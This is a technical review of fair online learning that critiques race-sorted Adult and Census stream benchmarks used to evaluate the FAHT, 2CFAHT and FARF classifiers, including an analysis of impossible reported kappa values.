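Accurate forecasts can conflict with statistical parity. In *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021) assume that applicants are independent draws from one population but let an adversary choose the labels. The lender learns an applicant's sex only after deciding. Plain calibration and parity are then compatible, because the lender can give everyone the same forecast, the overall repayment rate. When the lender sees an applicant's group before deciding, sleeping experts achieve low regret within each group. When the lender doesn't, this may be impossible unless the other features reveal the group.

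Calibration within each group can conflict with parity, which means equal average forecasts for men and women. Let $V$ be the total variation distance between men's and women's features, meaning the largest difference between the shares of men and women who fall into any one set of feature values. If sex affects the labels only through those features, the calibration error, added up over both groups, and the gap in average forecasts must sum to at least $V$. If $V$ is 0.3, for example, a parity gap of 10 percentage points implies a calibration error of at least 20 points. If the adversary can set labels by sex directly, the sum must be at least 1, so the same parity gap implies an error of at least 90 points.

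Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Fairness with Exponential Weights*, nevertheless guarantee exact parity at every decision, with no assumptions about applicants or labels. They redefine parity using a target population, which the lender receives before each applicant arrives and which specifies how common each set of features is among men and among women. The lender's policy must accept both groups equally often in that population. Regret relative to the best policy that is always fair in this sense is of the order $\sqrt{T}$, even if the lender sees only the loss from the decision it made.

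The actual decisions can still be very unequal. If 30% of men and 30% of women in the target population have high salaries, a policy that accepts only high earners has exact parity in that population. But if all the women who actually apply have low salaries, the policy refuses every one of them. A lender can use past applicants as the target, but then a change in who applies affects the target only gradually.

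### Labels only for accepted applicants

Most of these results assume that the lender eventually sees every label. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, study a lender that sees repayment only for the people it accepts. They warn that a classifier can look fair on the data collected this way and still be very unfair across the whole population. But they assume that applicants and labels are independent draws from one fixed population.

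The lender must keep false positive rates nearly equal between groups in every round. It starts by accepting everyone, which reveals everyone's label and is fair because the false positive rate is 100% for both groups. It then uses these labels to rule out policies that look unfair, and learns which of the remaining ones is most accurate. It only needs to consider random mixtures of at most two classifiers, because with a single fairness constraint some such mixture is always optimal. The same method works for equal opportunity, which requires nearly equal false negative rates instead.

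The lender can trade accuracy for fairness by choosing a value of $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 1/2. Regret is then of the order $T^{2\alpha}$, and the gap in error rates exceeds the target by at most the order of $T^{-\alpha}$. For a million applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms, $\alpha = 1/4$ gives a regret of 1,000 and an excess gap of 3.2 percentage points, while $\alpha = 1/3$ gives a regret of 10,000 and an excess gap of 1 point.

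Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues prove that this trade-off is the best possible. They construct two almost identical populations and two accurate classifiers, each of which is fair in only one of the populations. To keep the gap within $\gamma$, the lender must see about $1/\gamma^2$ applicants to find out which population it faces. Until then it has to rely heavily on accepting or refusing everyone, which leads to more errors.

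Blum and Lykouris handle hidden labels without assuming a fixed population, but they guarantee only low regret within each group. Their lender accepts some randomly chosen applicants just to learn their labels. The table compares three ways of spreading out these trials, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is for a group of 10,000 among a million applicants, with ten groups in all.

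| Where the trials take place | Regret for a group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separately in each combination of groups | $2^{\lvert G\rvert/3}\,T_g^{2/3}$ | 4,700 |
| Once in every $T^{1/3}$ applicants | $T^{1/6}\,T_g^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| In blocks that adapt to group sizes | $\lvert G\rvert\,T_g^{3/4}$ | 10,000 |

One trial per 100 applicants gives the best bound here, but it requires making 10,000 loans regardless of risk. The bound for adaptive blocks equals the size of the group, so it guarantees nothing. For individual fairness, Bechavod and Roth also allow hidden labels and an arbitrary order, but at the slower rates given earlier.

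### From the worst order to ordinary data

The results differ mainly in what they assume about arrivals and labels.

| | Who arrives | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues, group ignored | Random | Fixed in advance, one change | Low regret rules out equal false negative rates |
| Blum and colleagues, group used | Random, unequal groups | React to the lender | Low regret rules out equal false negative rates |
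| Blum and colleagues, separate learners | Any order | Any | Equal error rates, if each predictor has them |
| Blum and Lykouris | Any order | Any | Low regret in each group |
| Chzhen and colleagues | Random | Any | Group calibration limits parity |
| Pasteris and colleagues | Any order | Any | Exact parity in a stated population |
| Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues | Random | Random, seen if accepted | Nearly equal false positive rates in every round |

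The two impossibility theorems show that every low-regret learner fails on some sequence, but not how common such sequences are. The sequence for learners that ignore the group looks fairly ordinary, since men and women arrive at random and the labels change only once. But it depends on a near tie between the predictors. Suppose men's repayment rate rises from 20% to 80%, instead of from zero to 100%. A noisy predictor that is wrong 25% of the time then beats the always-negative one in both halves, so the learner uses it throughout and the false negative rates are equal. If the noisy predictor is instead wrong slightly more than 35% of the time, the two are nearly tied in the first half, and the false negative rates differ by 19.5 points. A lender could therefore check whether its most accurate predictor changes over time, and whether the people who would repay in each group apply mostly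 before or after the change.

The theorem for learners that use the group requires labels that react to the lender's probabilities. Labels in a stored dataset are fixed, whatever their order, so the theorem doesn't apply to a race-sorted stream. The guarantees that hold for any order do apply to such a stream, but they only cover lenders that choose among fixed predictors or combine learners that have their own regret guarantees. A Hoeffding tree fits neither case because it builds its predictor as people arrive, and its own guarantee requires them to arrive in random order.

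## What sorting a dataset by a sensitive attribute changes

When Zhang and Zhao introduced 2CFAHT and Zhang and colleagues introduced FARF, they tested these classifiers, both built from Hoeffding trees, on the Adult and Census datasets sorted by race. All the records of one race come first, then all those of the next. The classifier goes through them once, deciding on each person before it learns the label. Race determines only the order, and the fairness score is the cumulative parity gap between men and women.

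Zhang and Zhao explain that few large datasets change over time, and that sorting these two is a way of "better simulating concept and fairness drifts". Zhang and colleagues also wanted to "possibly increase the learning bias". Neither team states which race came first or why a sequence of races should resemble a change over time. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives 1994 as the collection period for the whole Adult dataset, so the people in it don't differ by date. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, uses a separate term, categorical drift, for changes that follow categories in the data instead of time, and a race-sorted stream fits that description.

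### The kind of drift that sorting creates

Let $r_t$ be the race whose records are arriving at time $t$, $x$ a person's other features, and $y$ the label. If the records within each race are in random order, the people arriving at time $t$ follow the distribution

$$P_t(x,y) = P(x,y \mid r_t)$$

When a dataset is sorted by race, the data distribution stays the same within a segment and changes abruptly when the next race begins. The effect on a classifier depends on whether race is one of its features.

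If the sensitive attribute is one of the features, sorting doesn't change the relation between features and label. A Black woman with a given education and job has the same probability of a high income, $P(y \mid x,r)$, wherever her segment comes in the stream. Sorting changes only the mix of people, so it creates only covariate shift. This is probably what happened in the two papers. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists race among Adult's 14 features, and Zhang and Zhao also report 14 features.

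If race is left out, the classifier has to learn $P(y \mid x,r_t)$ instead, which changes between segments wherever race still helps to predict the label once the other features are known. Suppose that, among people with a certain education and job, 20% of Black people and 30% of White people have high incomes. When the White segment begins, the rate for people with the same recorded features jumps from 20% to 30%, which is real drift. If the other features account for the whole difference between races, there is again only covariate shift.

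Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, describe sorting by a feature and then hiding it as one of four common ways to simulate change when building a test stream from a fixed dataset. They add that drawing records at random within each segment removes other sources of drift. Neither Zhang and Zhao nor Zhang and colleagues mention hiding race.

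The distinction determines whether a learner has anything to forget. Souza and colleagues use the term temporal overlap for cases in which people with similar features belong to different classes at different times, so a learner has to discard what it learned earlier. When race is a feature, people from different segments never have exactly the same features, so one sufficiently detailed set of rules can correctly classify the whole stream. A learner could therefore do well without any mechanism for forgetting, although 2CFAHT extends FAHT by adapting to drift.

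Covariate shift can still be a problem for a tree. Race has only one value during the first segment, so the tree can't use it to split a leaf. Members of the second race then fall into leaves whose counts come entirely from the first race, and the tree may have to split on race separately in each of those leaves.

Souza and colleagues suggest testing for temporal overlap by training a separate classifier on each segment and another on all the data, then checking whether the separate classifiers do better on average. The result would be hard to interpret for Adult because some races have very few records. Yang and Meliou (2023), in *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift*, treat differences between demographic groups as a form of drift and also train a separate model for each group. They warn that such models can be poor when a group is small or nearly all its labels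 are the same. Because their groups are all present at once, their work supports treating each race as its own distribution but not presenting the races one after another.

### The final label gap is the same in any order

The cumulative label gap depends only on four running counts, whose final totals are the same whatever order people arrive in. The gap therefore always ends at its value for the whole dataset, and sorting changes only its values before then.

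A classifier that never updates makes the same decision about each person in any order, so sorting the dataset doesn't change its final accuracy or decision gap. If a streaming classifier scores differently on shuffled and sorted data, the order must have changed how it learned. The clearest way to measure the effect of sorting is therefore to run the same learner on both sorted and shuffled data, using several random shuffles to show how much the scores vary by chance.

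### Adult in race order

*Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) gives the number of people in Adult by race, sex and income, which is enough to calculate how the label gap changes along the sorted dataset. The counts cover only the 45,222 people with no missing values, so the final gap is 19.9 points rather than the full dataset's 19.45. The table lists the dataset's own racial categories in alphabetical order. The last column is for the reverse order and reads from bottom to top.

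| | People | Women | Men with high incomes | Women with high incomes | Gap in segment | Cumulative gap, alphabetical | Cumulative gap, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Eskimo | 435 | 38.2% | 14.5% | 8.4% | 6.1 | 6.1 | 19.9 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,303 | 33.5% | 35.1% | 14.9% | 20.2 | 17.1 | 20.0 |
| Black | 4,228 | 49.3% | 19.0% | 6.0% | 13.0 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
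| Other | 353 | 35.7% | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.7 | 14.8 | 20.1 |
| White | 38,903 | 30.5% | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20.1 | 19.9 | 20.1 |

White people make up 86% of these records. When the records are sorted alphabetically by race, the race changes four times, after 435, 1,738, 5,966 and 6,319 people, all within the first 14% of the stream. The remaining 38,903 people are all White and come from one unchanging distribution.

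The cumulative gap, by contrast, rises from 14.8 points to 19.9 during the White segment, reaching 19 only after about 10,000 White people have arrived, even though the gap among new arrivals is 20.1 points throughout. A chart of the cumulative gap would seem to show discrimination slowly increasing for most of the stream, although the last real change happened near the start.

In the reverse order, the cumulative gap is 20.1 points after the White segment and stays within about a quarter of a point of that until the end. The last segments have gaps as low as 6.1 points, but they contain too few people to change the cumulative gap much. The same records can therefore make the cumulative gap move considerably or hardly at all, depending on which race comes first.

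Both orders are plausible. Sorting the category names alphabetically puts White last. But the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists White first, so a program that numbers the categories in that order and sorts by number would put White first. Without knowing the order, readers can't tell which of these two very different streams the learners received.

The differences between the smallest segments are also uncertain. The American Indian segment has only 14 women with high incomes, and the Other segment only 9. The gaps in these segments have standard errors of about 3 points each, so the difference between 6.1 and 8.7 points could easily be due to chance. The change from 13.0 points among Black people to 20.1 among White people is much clearer.

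Sorting by race also changes the proportion of women, from 49% of the Black segment to 31% of the White one. But a race-sorted stream is a poor test of Zhang and colleagues' argument for giving successful men less weight, because it doesn't create the long periods without successful women that they mention. Women with high incomes make up between one in 39 and one in 20 people in every segment, compared with one in 27 in the whole dataset.

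### Early changes and late changes test different things

When the dataset is sorted alphabetically by race, the first changes of race come before a tree has learned much. With the settings in the earlier example (an error probability of one in ten million and a tie threshold of 0.05), an ordinary Hoeffding tree needs a lead of 0.136 in information gain to split after the first 435 people. If no question has a large enough lead, the tree may not split until person 3,224. Until then it would be a single leaf, with no splits for the first two changes of race to make out of date. If leaves predict their most common label, it would have refused everyone up to that point.

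If White people come first, a tree learns from 38,903 people before the group changes. The later segments then test whether a mature model can adapt, but the four of them contain only 6,319 people in total. Drift detectors also need time to detect a change. Suppose the groups are in alphabetical order, ADWIN monitors a learner's errors with $\delta = 0.01$, and its window still contains the whole Black segment. Even at the end of the 353-person Other segment, that segment's error rate would have to differ from the earlier rate by about 15 percentage points to trigger an alarm.

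Whichever order the researchers use, 86% of the decisions concern White people. If a learner's accuracy falls by 10 percentage points in all the other segments, its accuracy over the whole stream falls by only 1.4 points. The final score is therefore a poor measure of how well the learner handled the changes that sorting was meant to create. Scores for each segment would be more useful, and researchers could easily report them because they know where each segment begins.

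An advantage of sorting is that it gives known points of change in a dataset of real people and real labels. *Learning under Concept Drift* points out that the exact times of change in real-world datasets are unknown, which makes it hard to judge whether a learner reacted in time.

### Sorting by sex, the attribute being measured

If researchers sorted the Adult dataset by sex in alphabetical order, all 14,695 women would come first. The gap between men's and women's acceptance rates would be undefined until the first man arrived, and by then every decision about a woman would be final.

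If a dataset is sorted by sex and the classifier must finish with equal acceptance rates, the first group's rate becomes the target for the second, and any correction must be made in decisions about the second group. Suppose women come first and the classifier accepts 8% of them. It can then accept only 8% of the men, or about 2,442, so it must refuse at least 7,097 of the 9,539 men with high incomes. If men come first and the classifier accepts 25% of them, it must accept about 3,674 women. Only 1,669 women have high incomes, so at least 2,005 of those acceptances will be wrong.

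Some fairness methods would stop working. FARF reduces the weight of men with positive labels when the cumulative gap favours men. If men come first and the gap counts as zero until both groups have appeared, as Cano and colleagues define it, FARF makes no correction during the male segment. Once women arrive and the gap becomes positive, no men are left to reweight, so the correction never applies. FAHT has a similar problem because it can't calculate how much a question reduces the gap between men and women in a leaf that has received only one sex.

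Sorting by sex creates no lasting drift in the label gap. If the records are in random order within each sex, the rate stays at about 11.4% throughout the women's segment and about 31.2% throughout the men's. The cumulative gap is erratic for the first few men and then settles near 19.9 points. A sliding window of 500 people can rarely measure the gap, since it contains both sexes at only 499 positions in the stream.

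A lender using the race-sorted stream would have the same problem if it tried to measure fairness by race. With the races in alphabetical order, it would decide on all the non-White applicants before the first White applicant appeared. The published experiments avoid this by sorting by one sensitive attribute and measuring the gap for another.

### Age, region and gradual mixtures

Age has a natural order, which race doesn't. According to Souza and colleagues, sorting by an unordered category usually produces abrupt changes, while sorting by an ordered one can produce incremental drift, with many small steps between the first population and the last. Income generally rises with age, as Zhang and Zhao note, so an Adult stream sorted from youngest to oldest would probably start with very few high earners and gain more as it went on. Changes would also be spread over the stream instead of bunched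 at one end. Acharya and colleagues sorted people by age to test predictions of medical costs. If age is a feature, however, the drift is still only covariate shift.

Regions have no single natural order, but a lender could create one by opening branches in one region after another. A fully sorted stream would still be unrealistic, because the lender would have to close its old branches whenever it moved to a new region. Souza and colleagues discuss the related case of Forest Covertype, a dataset of squares on a map. The squares can be ordered in countless ways, each with different consequences for a learner, and the dataset's documentation doesn't specify which order was used.

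Researchers could make the change between two races less abrupt with gradual drift, which mixes the segments so that the next person comes from the old population with a falling probability and from the new one with a rising probability. If the Black and White segments overlap this way, the label gap is 18.3 points when half of the arrivals are Black and half are White. This is larger than the average of the two segments' gaps, 16.6 points, because White people in Adult are more often men and so make up a larger share of the men in the mixture than of the women. The small segments limit this approach, since a transition lasting 1,000 people would be longer than the whole American Indian or Other segment.

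Gradual mixing also keeps the sorted stream's most unrealistic feature, which is that nobody of a given race applies again once that race's segment is over. A learner can therefore forget everything about Black applicants after their segment without its performance suffering. A real lender whose population changed would normally still receive some applicants from every group, and forgetting how to judge them would do harm.

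A more realistic test would keep every race in the stream and vary their shares, which would produce far less fairness drift than sorting by race. In a stream of only Black and White people from Adult, raising the Black share from 5% to 15% would lower the label gap between men and women from 20.1 points to 20.0. The seven-point difference between the two segments appears only when one race completely replaces the other.

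### Criticism of reordered benchmarks

Most studies of fair stream learning that use Adult don't sort it. Iosifidis and colleagues used it in file order for FEI and later shuffled it for FABBOO, where they also used loan and police records that do have a temporal character. Results on Adult can therefore come from sorted, shuffled or file-order streams, and results from different kinds of stream aren't directly comparable even when the classifiers and fairness measures are the same.

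The best-known criticism of reordering concerns Poker-hand, a dataset of five-card hands. Each deal is independent, so there is no reason for the distribution of hands to change over time. Souza and colleagues found that a popular software package supplies the dataset in a different order from the original. A trivial classifier that always repeats the previous label is right 43% of the time on the original data and 75% on the reordered data, where a classifier with a drift detector reaches 62%. A learner can therefore do well on the reordered data by exploiting runs of equal labels, without learning how the cards determine the label.

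Souza and colleagues don't object to reordering a dataset, but they ask researchers to explain any unnatural order, because that order alone creates the difficulties that make the data a stream problem. The papers on FARF and 2CFAHT explain their order only in part, since they name the sorting attribute but don't give the order of its values.

Sorting Adult by race avoids the fault in Poker-hand. If the records are in random order within each race, repeating the previous label would be right 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.7% in a fully shuffled stream, so the sorting creates hardly any runs of equal labels for a learner to exploit. The records still aren't independent draws. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) shows that any stream with concept drift also has temporal dependence. Here the dependence is extreme for race, since guessing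 that the next applicant has the same race as the last would be wrong only four times.

A single sorted stream also tests only one arrangement of changes. Souza and colleagues describe a proposal by Žliobaitė to run several tests on controlled rearrangements of the same data, keeping neighbouring records together. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) address the same concern in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* by shuffling a real dataset to remove any unknown drift, introducing a change at a random point, and repeating this over many trials. Varying the arrangement would be easy for race-sorted Adult, because its five segments can be put in only 120 orders. A researcher could run a learner on all of them, reshuffling the records within each race every time, and report how much its accuracy and parity gap depend on the order of the groups.

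## What the experiments on race-sorted data found

The published experiments did not vary the order of the groups. Zhang and Zhao, and Zhang and colleagues, report one accuracy and one cumulative parity gap for each method on each dataset. The table combines their results, with gaps in percentage points. The last row, added for comparison, is for a classifier that refuses everyone.

| | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy | Census: gap | Census: accuracy |
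|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 24.14 | 82.16% | 6.61 | 93.11% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 23.20 | 84.62% | 7.24 | 94.06% |
| Adaptive random forest | 24.17 | 84.51% | 6.64 | 94.18% |
| FEI | 23.06 | 74.27% | 6.64 | 80.06% |
| FAHT | 17.20 | 81.62% | 3.63 | 93.06% |
| 2CFAHT | 11.15 | 85.01% | 0.88 | 95.03% |
| FARF | 8.89 | 84.19% | 0.07 | 94.83% |
| Refusing everyone | 0 | 76.07% | 0 | 93.80% |

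FARF has the smallest gap on both datasets and 2CFAHT the highest accuracy. Neither paper tests the two methods together, but the Hoeffding tree, FAHT and FEI have the same scores in both papers. The two teams, which share an author, therefore probably used the same streams and even the same runs. That makes 2CFAHT and FARF comparable, but neither paper independently confirms the other's baselines.

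2CFAHT's accuracy is surprising, because correcting for fairness usually lowers accuracy, yet 2CFAHT beat every method that made no correction. On Census it also came close to the 95.2% accuracy that Silicon Graphics, which prepared the dataset, reports for C4.5, a decision tree program trained in the ordinary way. C4.5 could go through its training data repeatedly, whereas 2CFAHT processed each person's record once, and its score includes the decisions it made before it had learned much.

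FEI did so badly that the comparison is weak evidence about it. On the Adult dataset, it was less accurate than refusing everyone would have been. FEI had done far better in its original paper, and neither later paper states which classifier or repair it used for FEI.

### Compared with refusing everyone

On Census, refusing everyone is both fairer and more accurate than using the Hoeffding tree or FAHT. 2CFAHT and FARF are only slightly more accurate than refusing everyone. Compared with refusing everyone, each correct acceptance adds one correct decision and each wrong acceptance removes one. FARF's lead of 1.03 points therefore means that its correct acceptances outnumbered its wrong ones by about 3,080. Census contains about 18,560 high earners, so FARF found at least 16% of them, but its accuracy and gap are not enough to determine how many more it found.

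The baseline of Wang and colleagues, which mixes random refusals into an ordinary classifier's decisions, is a harder test. In the table, it mixes in just enough refusals to give the ordinary classifier the same gap as the fair one.

| | Ordinary classifier | Adult: fair method | Adult: random refusals | Census: fair method | Census: random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAHT | Hoeffding tree | 81.6% | 80.4% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
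| 2CFAHT | Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 85.0% | 80.2% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| FARF | Adaptive random forest | 84.2% | 79.2% | 94.8% | 93.8% |

FAHT does about a point better than random refusals on Adult and worse than them on Census. If the reported scores are right, 2CFAHT and FARF achieved results that random refusals can't, especially on Adult.

Zhang and colleagues also say that FARF reduced the gap on Census by a factor of 51.8 compared with FAHT. That factor means little because its denominator is FARF's gap of only 0.07 points. If FARF accepted about 2% of people, chance alone would give the gap a standard deviation of about 0.05 points, so 0.07 is hardly different from zero.

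### Which parts of 2CFAHT and FARF closed the gap

Unlike FAHT, 2CFAHT uses a new split score and replaces subtrees when accuracy or fairness worsens. Zhang and Zhao tested these two changes separately.

| | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy | Census: gap | Census: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAHT | 17.20 | 81.62% | 3.63 | 93.06% |
| FAHT with the new score | 16.02 | 81.01% | 2.61 | 92.82% |
| FAHT with drift adaptation | 19.14 | 83.76% | 2.20 | 94.14% |
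| 2CFAHT (both) | 11.15 | 85.01% | 0.88 | 95.03% |

They conclude that drift adaptation also lowers discrimination. On Adult, it did so only in combination with the new score. With the old score, adaptation made the tree 2.1 points more accurate but widened the gap by 1.9 points. The new score alone narrowed the gap by 1.2 points, and the two changes together narrowed it by 6 points. This may be because 2CFAHT adjusts the weight of fairness before it grows a new subtree, an adjustment that has no effect under the old score. But with one run per version, luck could also account for part of the result.

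The explanation that they give for the fairer trees is weak. On Adult, 2CFAHT begins with marital status, which they describe as less biased than the capital gains that the plain tree begins with. In the correlations that Zhang and Ntoutsi published for the same dataset, however, sex has a correlation of 0.18 with marital status and only −0.05 with capital gains. (Neither figure means much, since marital status is a category and its numbering is arbitrary.)

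For FARF, the question is how much depends on its sampling rule, which gives successful men less weight in training.

| | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy | Census: gap | Census: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | 24.17 | 84.51% | 6.64 | 94.18% |
| FARF without a sampling rule | 16.32 | 84.31% | 1.34 | 94.13% |
| More weight for successful women | 19.36 | 83.26% | 1.10 | 94.17% |
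| Both kinds of reweighting | 10.53 | 81.64% | 0.45 | 93.95% |
| FARF | 8.89 | 84.19% | 0.07 | 94.83% |

Zhang and colleagues call the sampling rule critical to their results. On Adult, it accounts for about half of the difference between the ordinary forest and FARF. On Census, 5.3 of the 6.6 points disappeared before the sampling rule was added, so most of the reduction must come from FARF's other parts. These are the fair split score and the rules that replace trees and weight their votes by fairness. These rules can favour trees that refuse everybody, which is a particular danger on Census. The forest as a whole did not refuse everybody, since its accuracy was 94.13%, but refusing everybody would have scored only a third of a point lower.

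Giving successful women more weight widened the gap on Adult by 3 points, although the method should have narrowed it. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that this method would be weak, but their reasons don't explain why it would widen the gap.

### How many women gained

A smaller gap can mean more loans for women or fewer for men. Zhang and Zhao published the number of women that each tree accepted, which is enough to work out the rest. On Adult the plain Hoeffding tree accepted 814 of 16,192 women, or 5.0%. Its gap was 24.1 points, so it must have accepted 29.2% of the 32,650 men. FAHT accepted 1,030 women, or 6.4%, and with a gap of 17.2 points it must have accepted 23.6% of men:

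$$\underbrace{24.1-17.2}_{6.9} \;=\; \underbrace{(6.4-5.0)}_{\text{women: }1.3\text{ unrounded}} + \underbrace{(29.2-23.6)}_{\text{men: }5.6}$$

FAHT accepted 216 more women and about 1,830 fewer men than the plain tree did. About four fifths of the reduction in the gap comes from accepting fewer men.

Together, these counts and the accuracy also show how many high earners each tree accepted. The first two rows of numbers for each tree come from the counts and the gap, and calculating the percentages also requires the accuracy.

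| | Hoeffding tree | FAHT | 2CFAHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women accepted | 814 | 1,030 | 1,163 |
| Adult: men accepted | 9,520 | 7,690 | 5,990 |
| Adult: high earners accepted | 57% | 49% | 49% |
| Adult: low earners accepted | 9.9% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| Census: women accepted | 1,782 | 1,383 | 1,501 |
| Census: men accepted | 11,130 | 6,480 | 2,650 |
| Census: high earners accepted | 29% | 15% | 21% |
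| Census: low earners accepted | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

On Census, FAHT accepted 399 fewer women than the plain tree. The gap between men's and women's acceptance rates still shrank, because the rate fell by 0.3 percentage points for women and 3.2 for men.

Zhang and Zhao nevertheless write that FAHT's split score "worked to benefit the positive classification of the deprived group" on both datasets. They base this on McNemar's test, which uses only the women whom the two trees classify differently and tests whether chance could explain why one tree favors more of them than the other. On Census, the difference is highly significant, but FAHT gave fewer women a positive decision, since 961 got one only from the plain tree and 562 only from FAHT.

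Accepting fewer men can narrow the gap by correcting mistakes, as 2CFAHT mostly did on Adult. It made about 3,190 fewer acceptances than the plain tree, and about 70% of those it dropped were of low earners, whom the plain tree had accepted wrongly. FAHT made about 1,610 fewer acceptances than the plain tree, but nearly 60% of those it dropped were of high earners, so it narrowed the gap mostly by making new mistakes.

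These conclusions depend on counts that contradict each other. In the table that tests 2CFAHT's parts separately, FAHT accepts 826 women on Adult instead of 1,030. If that is right, FAHT accepted only 12 more women than the plain tree, and almost all of the reduction came from refusing men. In the same table, 2CFAHT accepts 1,989 women on Census instead of 1,501. Women did better under 2CFAHT than under the plain tree if 1,989 is correct, and worse if 1,501 is.

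Another oddity is that the numbers nearly match those in the same kind of table that Zhang and Ntoutsi published in 2019 for data in random order.

| Women accepted by | Adult, random order | Adult, race order | Census, random order | Census, race order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trees | 527 | 493 | 824 | 821 |
| Only the plain tree | 310 | 321 | 963 | 961 |
| Only FAHT | 523 | 537 | 564 | 562 |
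| Neither | 14,832 | 14,841 | 153,424 | 153,431 |

On Census, no count of women differs by more than 7 between the race order and the random order, although the 155,775 women arrived in a completely different order and the plain tree made about 5,800 more errors. When Iosifidis and colleagues ran FAHT on ten random orders of Census, the share of high earners it found had a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, or about 1,240 people, so a difference of five in the number of women FAHT accepted would be a remarkable coincidence. For Adult, the test statistic printed with the race-order counts is 53.954, which matches the random-order counts. The race-order counts give 53.875. Both findings make the counts of women weaker evidence than they first seem.

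### FARF's kappa values are impossible

Accuracy is a poor guide when one label is rare, so Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy that a classifier would get by handing out the same number of positive decisions at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Kappa is a sensible check on Census because a classifier that refuses everyone has a kappa of zero. FARF's reported kappa there is 90.33%, which would mean it found nearly all the high earners with few mistakes.

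That isn't possible with an accuracy of 94.83%. For a given accuracy, when positive labels are the minority, kappa is highest if every error is a wrong acceptance. On Adult, Silicon Graphics gives the share of positive labels as 23.93%, and FARF was wrong about 15.81% of people. It could therefore have accepted at most 39.74%. Random decisions at that rate would be right

$$c = 0.3974\times0.2393+0.6026\times0.7607 = 55.35\%$$

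of the time, so kappa is at most $(84.19-55.35)/(100-55.35)$, or 64.6%. The reported value is 77.54%. The same calculation for the other methods gives the following limits.

| | Adult: reported | Adult: highest possible | Census: reported | Census: highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 68.15% | 61.0% | 87.54% | 61.0% |
| FAHT | 70.48% | 60.0% | 88.14% | 60.8% |
| Adaptive random forest | 78.15% | 65.2% | 90.41% | 65.2% |
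| FEI | 54.27% | 48.4% | 84.27% | 31.5% |
| FARF | 77.54% | 64.6% | 90.33% | 68.0% |

All 18 distinct kappa values in the FARF paper are too high for the accuracies reported with them, whatever the share of positive labels. FEI's kappa on Census is even higher than its accuracy, which is impossible because correcting for chance agreement can only lower the score. Averaging kappa over parts of the stream would not explain this, since the same limit holds in every part.

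Results from other sources suggest much lower kappa values. Kappa can't exceed the correlation between a classifier's decisions and the true labels, and Zhang and Zhao report that correlation on Adult as 0.50 for the Hoeffding tree and 0.44 for FAHT. Iosifidis and colleagues ran FAHT on shuffled data and measured an average kappa of 51% on Adult and 36% on Census.

The accuracies may still be correct, but without the kappas there is little evidence that FARF finds many high earners on Census. A count of its positive decisions for men and women would show whether it does.

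### Random order against race order

The 2019 FAHT paper used data in random order and the later papers used data sorted by race, so readers can compare results from the two orders for the Hoeffding tree and FAHT.

| | Random order | Race order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree, Adult gap | 22.59 | 24.14 | +1.55 |
| Hoeffding tree, Adult accuracy | 83.91% | 82.16% | −1.75 |
| FAHT, Adult gap | 16.29 | 17.20 | +0.91 |
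| FAHT, Adult accuracy | 81.83% | 81.62% | −0.21 |
| Hoeffding tree, Census gap | 6.84 | 6.61 | −0.23 |
| Hoeffding tree, Census accuracy | 95.06% | 93.11% | −1.95 |
| FAHT, Census gap | 3.20 | 3.63 | +0.43 |
| FAHT, Census accuracy | 94.28% | 93.06% | −1.22 |

Accuracy was 0.2 to 2 points lower when the data was sorted by race. The final fairness gap changed little, and not always in the same direction, even though the sorting may have been meant to produce strong fairness drift.

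The changes in FAHT's gap are no larger than the variation between random orders. In the ten shuffles by Iosifidis and colleagues, FAHT's gap averaged 16.8 points on Adult with a standard deviation of 1.2, and 3.0 points on Census with a standard deviation of 0.9. All four FAHT gaps in the table are within one standard deviation of those averages.

The lower accuracy on Census is harder to attribute to chance. High earners are so rare there that a change of 6.7 percentage points in the share of them found changes accuracy by only about 0.4 points. On Adult, about 86% of people are White, so if the Hoeffding tree's 1.75-point loss of accuracy came only from the smaller groups, accuracy across those groups would have to fall by about 12 points.

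But these papers don't show whether the order caused the difference. No paper reports results for the same method in both orders, so the software or its settings may have changed between 2019 and the later experiments. Each score appears to come from a single run, with no measure of spread. The papers also don't state which race came first, and the choice matters a great deal on Adult. 2CFAHT and FARF, which show the largest improvements, have no random-order results. They might have done just as well on shuffled data, in which case their success would have nothing to do with drift.

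### An experiment that would isolate the order

If every method ran on the same records in both orders, with the same code and settings, the effect of order on a method would be

$$\Delta = \text{average score in race order} - \text{average score in random order}$$

Testing whether FARF copes with sorting better than an ordinary forest would mean subtracting the forest's $\Delta$ from FARF's, but the published figures allow this comparison only for FAHT and the Hoeffding tree. Sorting widened FAHT's gap by 0.6 points less than the Hoeffding tree's on Adult and by 0.7 points more on Census, so neither tree coped better on both datasets.

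Census and Adult each have five racial categories, so a researcher could run all 120 race orders of each dataset and compare the results with 120 fully random orders. Ten runs of each kind would be too few to detect the 0.9-point change in FAHT's gap on Adult, because with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.5 points. With 120 runs of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.15 points, provided the gap varies no more in race order than in random order.

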